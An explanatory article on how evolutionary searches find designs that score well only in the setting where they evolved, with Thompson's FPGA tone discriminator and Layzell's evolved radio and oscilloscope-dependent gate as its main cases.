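# Goal misspecification in evolutionary search: solutions that work only where they were evolved

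## What does an evolutionary search optimise, and how can it meet the goal in one place only?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good designs. A program scores many candidate designs, keeps the better-scoring ones, varies them and repeats. The best-known method is the genetic algorithm, which stores each candidate as a string of symbols, by analogy with DNA. Engineers have used evolutionary search to design electronic circuits, antennas, lenses and robot gaits, and to repair faulty software. They supply a way of scoring candidates, but they don't have to tell the program how a good design works.

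An evolutionary search can return a design that scores very well but is useless to the person who ran it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They chose the accounts from 90 submissions as a kind of greatest hits, so the collection doesn't show how often searches go wrong.

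Some of these designs do exactly what the engineer asked on the chip, on the bench or in the simulator where they evolved, but stop doing it elsewhere. A search small enough to run by hand can produce such a design.

### One cycle by hand

In this invented example, an engineer wants a small board to put out 8 volts. The board has five switches, and a string of five bits describes their settings, with 1 for closed and 0 for open. Closing the first switch adds 1 volt to the output, the second and third add 2 volts each, and the fourth adds 3. The fifth connects a loose lead with no voltage source of its own. The lead runs past a motor on the same bench and, unknown to the engineer, picks up 3 volts while the motor is running.

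The engineer writes a *fitness function*, the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into the score the program uses for selection. Here the score is 8 minus the distance between the output and 8 volts, so a board that outputs exactly 8 volts scores 8. The program makes four random strings, sets the switches to match each string in turn, and measures the output while the motor runs. The scores are 5 for 01010, 4 for 10001, 2 for 00100 and 1 for 10000.

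In selection, the program keeps the two best strings, 01010 and 10001, as parents. In crossover, it cuts both after the second bit and swaps the tails, which produces the children 01001 and 10010. In mutation, it flips a few bits at random. Suppose it flips the fourth bit of the first child, which becomes 01011. The two children replace the two weakest strings, and the program scores the new population. The string 01011 closes the second, fourth and fifth switches, which gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 volts, a perfect score after one cycle.

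| String | Origin | Output, motor running | Output, motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01010 | first population, kept | 5 V | 5 V |
| 10001 | first population, kept | 4 V | 1 V |
| 10010 | child | 4 V | 4 V |
| 01011 | child, after mutation | 8 V | 5 V |
| 11110 | not yet found | 8 V | 8 V |

Working programs vary these steps. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, describe several ways of choosing parents. In one common method, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score. In the first population above, 01010 would have a 5 in 12 chance at each draw, and 10000 would have a 1 in 12 chance. Weak strings can therefore still pass on a useful piece. Many programs also copy the best candidate into the next generation unchanged.

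Searches are usually far larger, too. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used 50 strings of 1,800 bits each, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Each candidate took about five seconds to measure, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

### What the score depends on

While the motor runs, the strings 01011 and 11110 have the same score. When the motor is switched off, the board set to 01011 drops to 5 volts. The string 11110 would give 8 volts with or without the motor, because it closes the four switches connected to a real source. Of the 32 possible strings, four reach 8 volts beside the running motor, and three of those four need the motor.

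The engineer had written down a rule about behaviour: an output close to 8 volts. But the program selected on scores, and each score came from a particular string on a particular bench at a particular hour. Written out in full, the quantity it maximised was

score = *s*(*m*(*b*(*x*, *e*)))

where *x* is the candidate and *e* the *evaluation setting*, meaning everything present when the program scores a candidate, whether or not the designer thought of it. The behaviour *b* comes from the two together. The instrument's reading of that behaviour is *m*, and *s* is the fitness function. A designer writes *s*, picks the instrument for *m*, and often leaves *e* to whatever the room contains. The motor is an *incidental feature*: a part of the evaluation setting that the designer did not intend the solution to use.

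Theorists have long had notation for objectives that depend on the environment. In *Robust Optimization Over Time*, a survey of optimisation under changing conditions, the objective is *f*(*x*, *α*(*t*)), where *α* stands for "environmental parameters" that vary with time. Sekanina, in *Evolvable Hardware*, models a changing environment as a set of fitness functions, one for each environment. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, list a change in the environment after the search has ended as a separate kind of uncertainty from noise in the score. They are right to separate the two, because an engineer can reduce noise by averaging repeated measurements, whereas a hundred more measurements of 01011 beside the running motor would all give 8 volts.

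Vié and colleagues observe that a candidate's code and its environment together determine its characteristics, but that most genetic algorithms map code to characteristics in the same way whatever the environment.

### Three failures with the same high score

The formula can go wrong in three places, and each needs a different fix. One hypothetical example is a search for a robot that cleans floors.

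The rule *s* may be at fault. A *misspecified measure* is a fitness function that gives high scores to behaviour nobody wanted, even in the evaluation setting. For example, if the designer rewards distance driven, the robot that scores highest may be one that circles a single clean spot all night.

A sound rule can still select behaviour that depends on *e*. A *location-specific solution* does what the designer wanted where it evolved, but does it worse or not at all elsewhere. For example, the robot cleans the whole laboratory by using the glare from the laboratory's only window to steer, but misses half the floor in any other room.

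A candidate can also get a high reading *m* through a fault in the simulator, test code or instrument that does the scoring. Such a score is called an *evaluator exploit*. For example, the robot parks its white casing in front of the camera that counts clean tiles.

This is a working division, and writers on the subject often don't separate the three kinds. Lehman and colleagues put examples of all three under one heading, for misspecified fitness functions. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, scored them by average ground speed and got tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over, which is a fault in the measure. In a program-repair search, one candidate exploited the evaluator by deleting the files that held the correct answers, after which the test code gave every candidate full marks. A group studying learning evolved neural networks that seemed to learn which items were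 poisonous but in fact relied on a feature of the setting, which was that food and poison always alternated.

Thompson's circuit for telling two tones apart lost about 7% of its fitness when he moved it to another region of the same chip. It appears in a different part of the collection, among unexpected but valid solutions, which is a fair description because the circuit did its task. This grouping suits a collection about surprise, but it is less helpful to someone repairing a search. Randomising the order of the items solved the problem with the poison-avoiding networks, without the need for a new fitness function.

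### Telling them apart

Three checks, made in order, will usually separate the failures.

The first check is to watch what the candidate does in the original setting, ignoring its score. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than their predecessors. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that toppled forwards and swung its foot into the air without jumping. Unwanted behaviour in the original setting suggests a problem with the measure or the evaluator. If the behaviour looks right, the candidate may still work only in that setting.

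The second check is to change the setting but keep the measure the same, for example by switching off the motor, moving the circuit to another chip, or shuffling the order of the food. If the score falls, the solution is probably specific to the setting in which it evolved. How much to change is a matter of judgement, because no device works everywhere. A fair test stays within the conditions in which the designer expects to use it.

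The last step is to check the score with an independent instrument. Thompson's experiment used an integrator, a circuit that adds up the output voltage over time, to produce the score, and he connected an oscilloscope to the same output so that he could see the waveform. If the second instrument contradicts the first, the high score is an evaluator exploit, but if the two agree and the behaviour is still unwanted, the problem is what the score measures.

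| Failure | Behaviour in the original setting | Score when the setting changes | Independent instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified measure | unwanted | usually stays high | agrees with the score |
| Location-specific solution | wanted | falls | agrees with the score |
| Evaluator exploit | usually unwanted | stays high while the faulty evaluator remains | contradicts the score |

For software, a fuller set of tests can serve as the second instrument, and it sometimes shows that a suspicious solution is correct. Babak Hodjat tried out a computing platform on a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The search returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran every possible case, and the solution passed them all. It was so short because it used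 the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. Lehman and colleagues compare this with Thompson's circuit. The comparison suggests also testing the rules on an engine that evaluates them in a different order, where they might fail.

Some real cases fit more than one row of the table. The networks that relied on alternating food ate correctly in the original setting but would have failed if the order had been shuffled, so they count as location-specific. But the measure also looks faulty, because the designers wanted learning and scored only correct eating. The rows are even harder to separate in simulations, because the same program often generates the candidate's behaviour and supplies the numbers for its score. An error in the simulated physics is then both an incidental feature of the setting and a fault in the evaluator.

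### Real hardware and simulation

A designer can score each candidate circuit or robot on real hardware, called *intrinsic evaluation*, or score every candidate in a simulator and build only the winner, called *extrinsic evolution*. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, credit both terms to the researcher Hugo de Garis. They explain that early experiments used simulation because nobody could manufacture a new circuit for every candidate in the time available. The field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit an engineer sets by loading a string of bits, removed that obstacle. A search can load a candidate onto the chip, measure it and overwrite it with the next.

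On real hardware, a search can use any physical property of the chip and its surroundings. Sekanina notes that an unconstrained search can draw on features of the platform and environment that designers normally leave unused. Gordon and Bentley list conditions that affected one evolved circuit, including temperature, power supply, small variations in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics and position on the chip. A fitness function written about output voltage leaves out these conditions, even though they are present at every measurement.

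A simulator excludes most of these but adds peculiarities of its own. Circuit simulators, for example, often allow extremely high currents. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in a standard simulator and could not build them because the designs relied on such behaviour. The simulated temperature was also always exactly 27°C, so a candidate's response to other temperatures never affected its score. The difference between a candidate's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world is called the *reality gap*. It also occurs in the other direction, as Adrian Stoica's group found that circuits evolved on real transistors might not work in software.

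A circuit evolved with intrinsic evaluation has therefore worked in at least one physical place, provided the instrument was sound, though it may fail elsewhere. A circuit that has run only in a simulator may not work in any physical place.

Designers can reduce either doubt by restricting what a candidate may contain. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory evolved logic circuits in simulation and allowed no feedback connections, so that no circuit could depend on the timing of the simulated gates. The circuits then behaved the same way on the chip, apart from a short delay. Gordon and Bentley therefore give more weight to such restrictions than to the choice between chip and simulator. They argue that a detailed enough simulator can represent any kind of circuit, though it may not be worth the time and effort.

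## What did Thompson's evolved circuit depend on?

Thompson's circuit for telling two tones apart is the best-known example of a solution that works only where it was evolved, and probably the most closely studied. He evolved it at the University of Sussex, presented it at a conference in 1996 and described it in the proceedings a year later. Nobody had previously applied an evolutionary search directly to the configuration of a real FPGA.

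### The task and the score

The input was a square wave, which alternates between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to go to 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards signal processing, though he noted that such a circuit could decode binary data arriving over a telephone line.

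The task is easy for a circuit that can measure time. Ordinary digital chips have a clock, a regular pulse that synchronizes their parts, and a circuit could count clock pulses during each cycle of the input. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work. Thompson allowed neither, and many people told him it couldn't work. The circuit could use only the chip's own logic cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while a cycle of the input lasts about a hundred thousand times as long.

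The chip was a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 by 64 cells, and the search used only a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell was wired to its four neighbours. Eighteen bits per cell set its logical function, where its inputs came from, and whether it passed a neighbour's signal straight through to another neighbour, for a total of 1,800 bits across the 100 cells. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so the program could load any string without checking it.

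To test each of the 50 strings in a generation, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, with no gaps between them. It shuffled the tones for every test, so a circuit that just alternated its output could match them only by luck. The integrator that produced the score restarted from zero for each tone.

Let *I*₁ be the sum of the five integrator readings for the 1 kHz tones, and *I*₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz tones. The fitness function was

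fitness = *c* × | *k*₁*I*₁ − *k*₂*I*₁₀ |

where *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973. The factor *c* only rescales the scores, and because the program chose parents by rank, its size had no effect on selection. A circuit with the same average output for both tones scores close to zero. The highest score goes to a circuit that stays at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, and the vertical bars, which mean "ignore the sign", make it irrelevant which tone gets which voltage.

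The two constants are so precise because they correct a small measurement error that had stalled the search. A plain wire that copies the input to the output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency and the two sums should be equal. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The ratio of the constants implies that it read about 0.7% higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz one, so with both constants set to 1, a plain wire got a small positive score. Thompson found that the search got stuck on such wires because they scored better than any circuit a few mutations away. He measured the effect and chose constants that brought a plain wire's score back to zero.

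The wire was a small evaluator exploit, in the sense used in the previous section. It did nothing useful but scored because of a quirk of the instrument. Thompson removed the exploit by correcting the fitness function for that particular integrator.

An earlier version of the score failed because it registered only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so it gave no credit for slight improvements. Averaging the voltage let the program distinguish a circuit that was slightly sensitive to frequency from one that wasn't sensitive at all.

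### From a constant output to a clean one

None of the first 50 random circuits could do any part of the task. The highest scorer held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input, and noise in the measurement gave it a score just above zero. Thompson photographed the oscilloscope screen during the search, and his descriptions of the best circuit at each stage show that the improvement was gradual.

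| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| First | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | nearly a copy of the input | nearly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional drops | nearly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, odd waveform | mostly low, odd waveform |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low | high, apart from rare spikes |
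| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

The outputs for the two tones swapped at some point between generations 1,400 and 2,800, which the fitness function allowed. Another 900 generations after the one shown in the last row produced no visible change. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

The intermediate waveforms would look absurd to a digital engineer. At generation 220, the output carried a ripple faster than the chip can make proper logical transitions. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output is normally fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that keep the output at those extremes except while it is switching. The search had no such rules, so any transistor behaviour that raised the score could survive.

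### Cells with no path to the output

The finished circuit was a tangle of feedback loops, so Thompson removed parts of it to find out which ones mattered. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, then deleted the cells and wires that weren't on any of those routes, which left about half the circuit.

Thompson then wrote a program to test the cells themselves. It picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1) and measured the fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. These measurements lasted longer than those during evolution but still missed some very small losses, which became noticeable once several clamps had accumulated. To catch these losses, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for an occasional stray spike.

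Some of the 32 remaining cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. He had deleted them in the tracing step, but the circuit performed worse when he clamped them.

Some grey cells mattered more than others. Clamping one in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or delaying its response to a change in tone. Clamping one in the bottom-right corner severely degraded the circuit, even though no neighbour used the result that cell computed. Two of the circuit's active connections did pass through it.

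Thompson concluded that the grey cells must affect their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested interaction through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but had not tested either. Many accounts of the experiment end there, although a later study made more progress on the question.

### How the circuit measured a pulse

The experimenters published a much more detailed analysis of the circuit in 1999. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. All three contain feedback loops, and the circuit's output comes from the loop in part C.

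In many of the gates in A and B, one input can determine the output regardless of the others. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is. The analysts found that whenever the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these two parts settle to fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low again. Meanwhile, part C holds its previous output.

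The output changes only when the input falls from high to low. Further tests showed that the circuit responds to the length of a single high pulse, which the fitness function had never required. A single 50-microsecond pulse, as in a 10 kHz wave, switches the output to high, and a single 500-microsecond pulse, as in a 1 kHz wave, switches it back to low. The output reaches the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

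The circuit's behavior was very hard to explain. Its output depended on the length of the pulse, but as far as anyone could tell, nothing that happened in the circuit during the pulse could have kept time.

The analysts therefore looked for hidden activity in several ways. They monitored the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change, and found that it returned to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought many internal signals out to the chip's pins, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed the circuit or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. Finally, they built a small detector on the chip to catch pulses too brief to show up at a pin, and it detected none in any of the loops.

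They also ran the circuit in a standard simulator, but it never did the task, even when they varied the time delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. They then built it from separate chips, using the same type of component that the FPGA uses for its gates and matching the relative delays, but that version didn't work either.

The analysts found a better clue in the search's records, which included the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, this circuit's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have the same logic diagram, because the mutations had made only changes such as altering where a cell took an input that it didn't use. The sensitivity to frequency must therefore have come from physical details that a logic diagram leaves out.

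The final circuit still contained a version of this behaviour. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. The difference appears in the first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C convert it into a steady high or low output. The analysts understood this conversion well enough to simulate it.

They could not find what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating glitches, warming of the chip by its own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between its two states. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse and so changes the state from which part A starts, but they said they couldn't be sure.

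The analysts did account for the grey cells. The time delays on the wires from part A to parts B and C turned out to be critical, and every grey cell lies next to those wires or forms part of their route. When the analysts altered the delays in their simulation, they got faults similar to those caused by interfering with the grey cells. So the grey cells seem to fine-tune a few sensitive delays, which fits the severe effect of the bottom-right cell, through which live connections passed. How a cell beside a wire changes the wire's delay isn't fully settled, and Thompson's two suggested mechanisms could still play some part.

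The analysts also judged it very unlikely that the circuit would run correctly for days and then slowly drift into some other behaviour, because every high pulse at the input resets the whole circuit to the same logical state. Such drift was a concern because the circuit has so many feedback loops, and a five-second test would never reveal it.

### Temperature, position and a second chip

A circuit whose timing relies on stray physical properties should change with temperature, because resistance, capacitance and delay all do, so Thompson measured the effect. The chip's case had been at 31.2°C, give or take 5 degrees, during evolution. At 31.2°C the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, and switched rapidly between the two voltages for those in between. The test tones were well outside this range on either side, so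 the circuit had a considerable margin for error.

He then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and on another occasion cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat moved the gap towards higher frequencies and cold moved it towards lower ones. At 43.0°C the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady and dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C the output for the 1 kHz tone was unsteady instead, with brief jumps to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly throughout the 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed during evolution.

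These are mild failures. The colder test was less than 3 degrees outside the range and the hotter one nearly 7, and in both the output was still correct most of the time. A device that needs a clean signal would fail, but one that averaged the output over a tenth of a second might still work. Conventional digital circuits, by contrast, usually show no change until they approach a thermal limit and then break down abruptly.

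Thompson also tested whether the circuit had come to rely on the particular transistors it evolved on. He loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest in the old region suffered the 7% loss mentioned earlier, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. He continued the search in the new region, and it recovered perfect behaviour within 100 generations. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the current best circuit again lost fitness, and a different member of the population worked perfectly.

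At five seconds per measurement, 100 generations of 50 circuits take about seven hours, compared with more than two weeks for the full run. The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise, so by the end it probably consisted of slight variants of one design. That would explain why one of them suited the new region almost immediately. So the design carried over well, but the fine adjustments that had made one variant the best were specific to one region.

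The test is limited because two regions of the same chip share a power supply, a package and a temperature, and were manufactured together. In 1997 Thompson only discussed what might happen on another chip, and proposed evolving on about ten at once. By 1999 the experimenters had loaded the circuit onto a second, nominally identical XC6216 and found that it performed worse, but they did not report by how much.

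The circuit performed slightly worse when the temperature changed by a few degrees or when it was moved to a new region of the chip. How much performance it lost on a second chip of the same model is unknown. It didn't work at all in simulation or when built from separate components. These results suggest that the circuit relied mainly on something common to XC6216 chips, and on the individual chip only for a final improvement in performance.

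### What the retellings say

Several published retellings of these results claim more than the measurements support, but most avoid the exaggerated claim that the circuit stopped working as soon as it was moved from its original spot.

Thompson's evolved circuit worked across a 10-degree range and made only brief errors just outside it. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab" and took advantage of quirks in how that one chip was made. The remark about temperature is fair if "work" means work perfectly, but it could easily lead a reader to think that any small change in temperature made the circuit fail.

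A popular article, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), reports that the final program "did not work reliably" on other FPGAs of the same type, which matches the 1999 finding. It is less accurate about the unconnected cells. It says there were five and that disabling any one of them stopped the chip from telling the tones apart, but Thompson's paper reports a severe effect for one grey cell and small effects for those in the opposite corner. The article also gives magnetic fields as the most likely explanation, although an analysis eight years earlier had traced the effect to time delays.

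*Circuit Shorts* (2021), from the electronics magazine Elektor, stays closest to the original paper. It describes a loss of fitness in another part of the chip, followed by further evolution, and correctly presents the effect of changing chips as Thompson's prediction. It leaves out that another member of the population was already nearly perfect in the new region, the detail that most weakens the popular version of the story. It also doesn't mention that the experimenters had tried a second chip by 1999.

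### The same question on modern chips

For years hardly anyone could check these results, because Xilinx stopped making the chip. Unusually, Xilinx had published what every configuration bit in the XC6200 series did. Later manufacturers kept that information secret, so researchers could not evolve the bits directly until outside engineers worked out the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

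Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to revive the method, but were still working on the tone circuit when they published. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) report mapping the old Xilinx design onto an iCE40 and evolving a working tone discriminator, with a set-up that reconfigured the chip over 130 times faster than previous approaches. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of one discontinued product. Whitley's doctoral dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), is on the same subject.

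Before evolving anything, Whitley and colleagues measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They hand-designed an oscillator, a ring of logic blocks in which each block triggers the next, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips in the same room at 20°C. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz. The fastest chip was nearly 6% faster than the slowest.

No search had any part in this design, though people sometimes take numbers like these as evidence about evolved circuits. They show how much any circuit will vary from chip to chip if its timing comes from the natural delays of its parts. Engineers normally use a clock to keep such differences from affecting the result. A circuit evolved without a clock has to get its timing from those delays or from some other physical property of the chip.

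They then evolved an oscillator. The target was *f* pulses per second, and a circuit that produced *n* pulses in a one-second test had a fitness of 1/|*f* − *n*|. A circuit that missed by 4 pulses scored 0.25, and one that missed by 100 scored 0.01. The best score rose slowly to 0.25 over about 70 generations, then jumped to the maximum of 1 within five generations.

On an oscilloscope, the winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter recorded a pulse each time the voltage rose again. Over repeated measurements, the frequency was off target by as much as 100 Hz. A circuit that far off would score about a hundredth of the maximum, so the winner's top score must have been partly luck in the one-second test. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may be too short to select for a stable rhythm.

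They loaded this circuit onto three other iCE40 chips. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the one it had evolved to produce. The circuit also depended on temperature. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts, but normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip to 7°C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to nearly its usual operating temperature.

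The earlier paper *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes evolved FPGA oscillators with the same two sensitivities. Their frequencies closely matched those the designers had specified, but changed with temperature and with the individual piece of silicon.

So the popular claim that the evolved circuit doesn't work at all on any other chip fits the 2021 oscillator much better than it fits the tone discriminator. The comparison is uneven, though, because the oscillator was erratic even on its own chip, it evolved for about 100 generations instead of 5,000, and the 2021 tests used far more extreme temperatures than a light bulb and an open window produce. Whitley and colleagues also transferred only the best circuit. If Thompson had done the same, he would have recorded the 7% loss and missed the near-perfect alternative in the same population.

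## What else in a laboratory have evolved circuits come to use?

Thompson's tone circuit relied mainly on the chip itself. Paul Layzell, who worked on the 1999 analysis of that circuit, also evolved his own circuits, some of which relied on other equipment in the room. The best known worked as a radio receiver.

Experimenters can't put a probe inside an FPGA, so Layzell built a board on which they can measure the connections between components. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a grid of wires joined by about 1,500 electronic switches, with sockets for ordinary components such as transistors. A string of bits determines which switches are closed, and a PC can set them all in under a millisecond. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms and can also store a little charge.

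### An oscillator without a capacitor

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. It had to run at 25 kHz and use only the board and ten transistors. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip, so Layzell wanted a design without any.

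In his preliminary experiments he rewarded only oscillation. A network of transistors oscillates only when its voltages and currents are within narrow limits, and random circuits almost never meet them, so there were no oscillating circuits to select. He therefore added a reward for amplitude, the size of the output signal, even if the signal was just noise.

The program took 20 readings of the output, 100 microseconds apart, so each candidate's score rested on 2 milliseconds of behaviour. The fitness function was

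fitness = *a* + *k* × *r* × (*T* − | *T* − *f* |) if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a* if *f* is 60 Hz or below

Here *a* is the average amplitude, *f* the average frequency and *T* the target of 25,000 Hz. The bracket is largest when *f* equals *T*, and a given error shrinks it by the same amount whether *f* is too high or too low. The factor *r* is the lowest of the 20 frequency readings divided by the highest, so it equals 1 for a steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more.

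The constant *k* is a property of the measuring instrument, which converted frequency to voltage and gave 3 volts at the target frequency. A steady 25 kHz signal therefore scored 3 points on top of its amplitude, and a steady 20 kHz signal scored 2.4. A signal that varied between 20 and 30 kHz but averaged 25 would score only 2.

The 60 Hz floor prevented circuits from earning frequency points by passing mains hum to their output. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and laboratory wiring readily picks up the hum.

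Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target.

### How a circuit scored without oscillating

Other circuits scored highly too, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

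The amplitude reward favoured amplifiers from the start, and an amplifier enlarges whatever reaches its input. In these circuits the input was copper tracks on the printed circuit board, which acted as an aerial. An aerial supplies very little current, so a circuit that draws much from it loses the signal. The tracks led to an open switch with an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of at least 100 million ohms, which drew almost no current.

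The instrument registered a frequency only for signals above 10 millivolts. An amplifier that raised a PC's signal just above that threshold could therefore start to score points for frequency as well. The signal was steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score, though it drifted over longer periods.

In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, stayed high while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed. This confirms the very high impedance, but it doesn't identify the PCs as the source. Bird and Layzell introduce the radio explanation with "It seems", and their paper reports no test with the PCs switched off. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a second account by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, uses the same cautious wording.

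Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that passed a computer's radiated hum through to the oscilloscope, whereas both papers describe several. It also groups that circuit with ones that had a steady output and frequency, but both papers describe an oscilloscope trace that was far from steady.

### More than one kind of failure

The radio is mainly a case of a misspecified fitness function, because the circuit did something nobody wanted even in the laboratory where it evolved. The function directly rewarded amplified noise, and its frequency term rewarded any steady output signal near 25 kHz, whether or not the circuit had generated it.

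It also resembles an evaluator exploit, because the converter measured a steady frequency but the oscilloscope showed that it wandered. A 2-millisecond sample was too short to reveal the wandering, just as a one-second count was too short for Whitley and colleagues' oscillator.

The circuit depended on nearby PCs, much as a location-specific solution depends on its surroundings, and its score would presumably fall in a room without them. But it isn't fully a location-specific solution, because it didn't do the wanted job anywhere.

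Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) have the same difficulty sorting cases in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. They separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, but say the two categories overlap somewhat. The radio would fit either category.

The right repair depends on how the failure is classified. A longer sample would have ruled out a wandering signal but not a steady transmission near 25 kHz. A metal screen around the board would have blocked the signals from the PCs, but amplifiers would still have earned points for noise from elsewhere. Dropping the amplitude reward would have brought back the problem that Layzell introduced it to solve.

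### The oscilloscope as part of the circuit

Layzell had already found a cleaner example of a location-specific solution in 1998, when he evolved a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. The search could use two transistors. The program applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, and the score was the total output for the low inputs minus the total for the high ones.

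For about 2,000 generations, no circuit performed reliably better than a constant output. Then a weak gate appeared, and within about 50 generations the search had made it work almost perfectly. But the gate shouldn't have worked, because current has to leave a circuit as well as enter it, and this circuit had no connection to the board's 0-volt line.

The current was leaving through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output. Its input has a resistance of 10 million ohms, which let enough current flow to 0 volts for this gate to work. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell add that the circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation.

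Any instrument that stays connected during the search is part of the evaluation setting, even an oscilloscope, the obvious independent check on a score. The oscilloscope here correctly showed a working gate. To find out whether the circuit works alone, a designer has to disconnect the oscilloscope and check the output some other way.

Layzell also unplugged one of the two transistors, which made no apparent difference, and replaced the whole transistor board with others, which gave almost identical scores. This gate depended on the oscilloscope but not on the particular transistors it evolved with.

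Another of Layzell's NOT gates used the switches as resistors. He put a poor hand-designed gate into the first population, and over 470 generations the best score rose from 32,000 to 97,000. Most of the gain came from connecting the transistor to 0 volts through several switches in parallel, which lowers their combined resistance. He found this by reading the switch settings and drawing the equivalent circuit. The dependence is probably harmless, because the switches on another copy of the board would have similar resistance.

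### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the 25 kHz oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, but a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage apparently still reached the circuits.

When the experimenters loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it ran whether the soldering iron was on or off, so the oscillator did not need the iron. The sudden change in the supply seems to have stopped an oscillation that could not restart by itself.

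In further tests, the oscillator didn't run if the program set the same switches in a different order while loading the circuit, even though the circuit diagram would be the same. Bird and Layzell suggest that the oscillator needed some initial condition, such as a charge left somewhere on the board, that arose only when the switches closed in the original order.

Unlike the tone circuit, an oscillator has no input pulses to reset it, so a bad start or a brief disturbance can have a lasting effect.

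### Individual transistors

The successful oscillators also depended on the transistors in the sockets. When the experimenters replaced them with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, far more than the 1% error allowed for a success.

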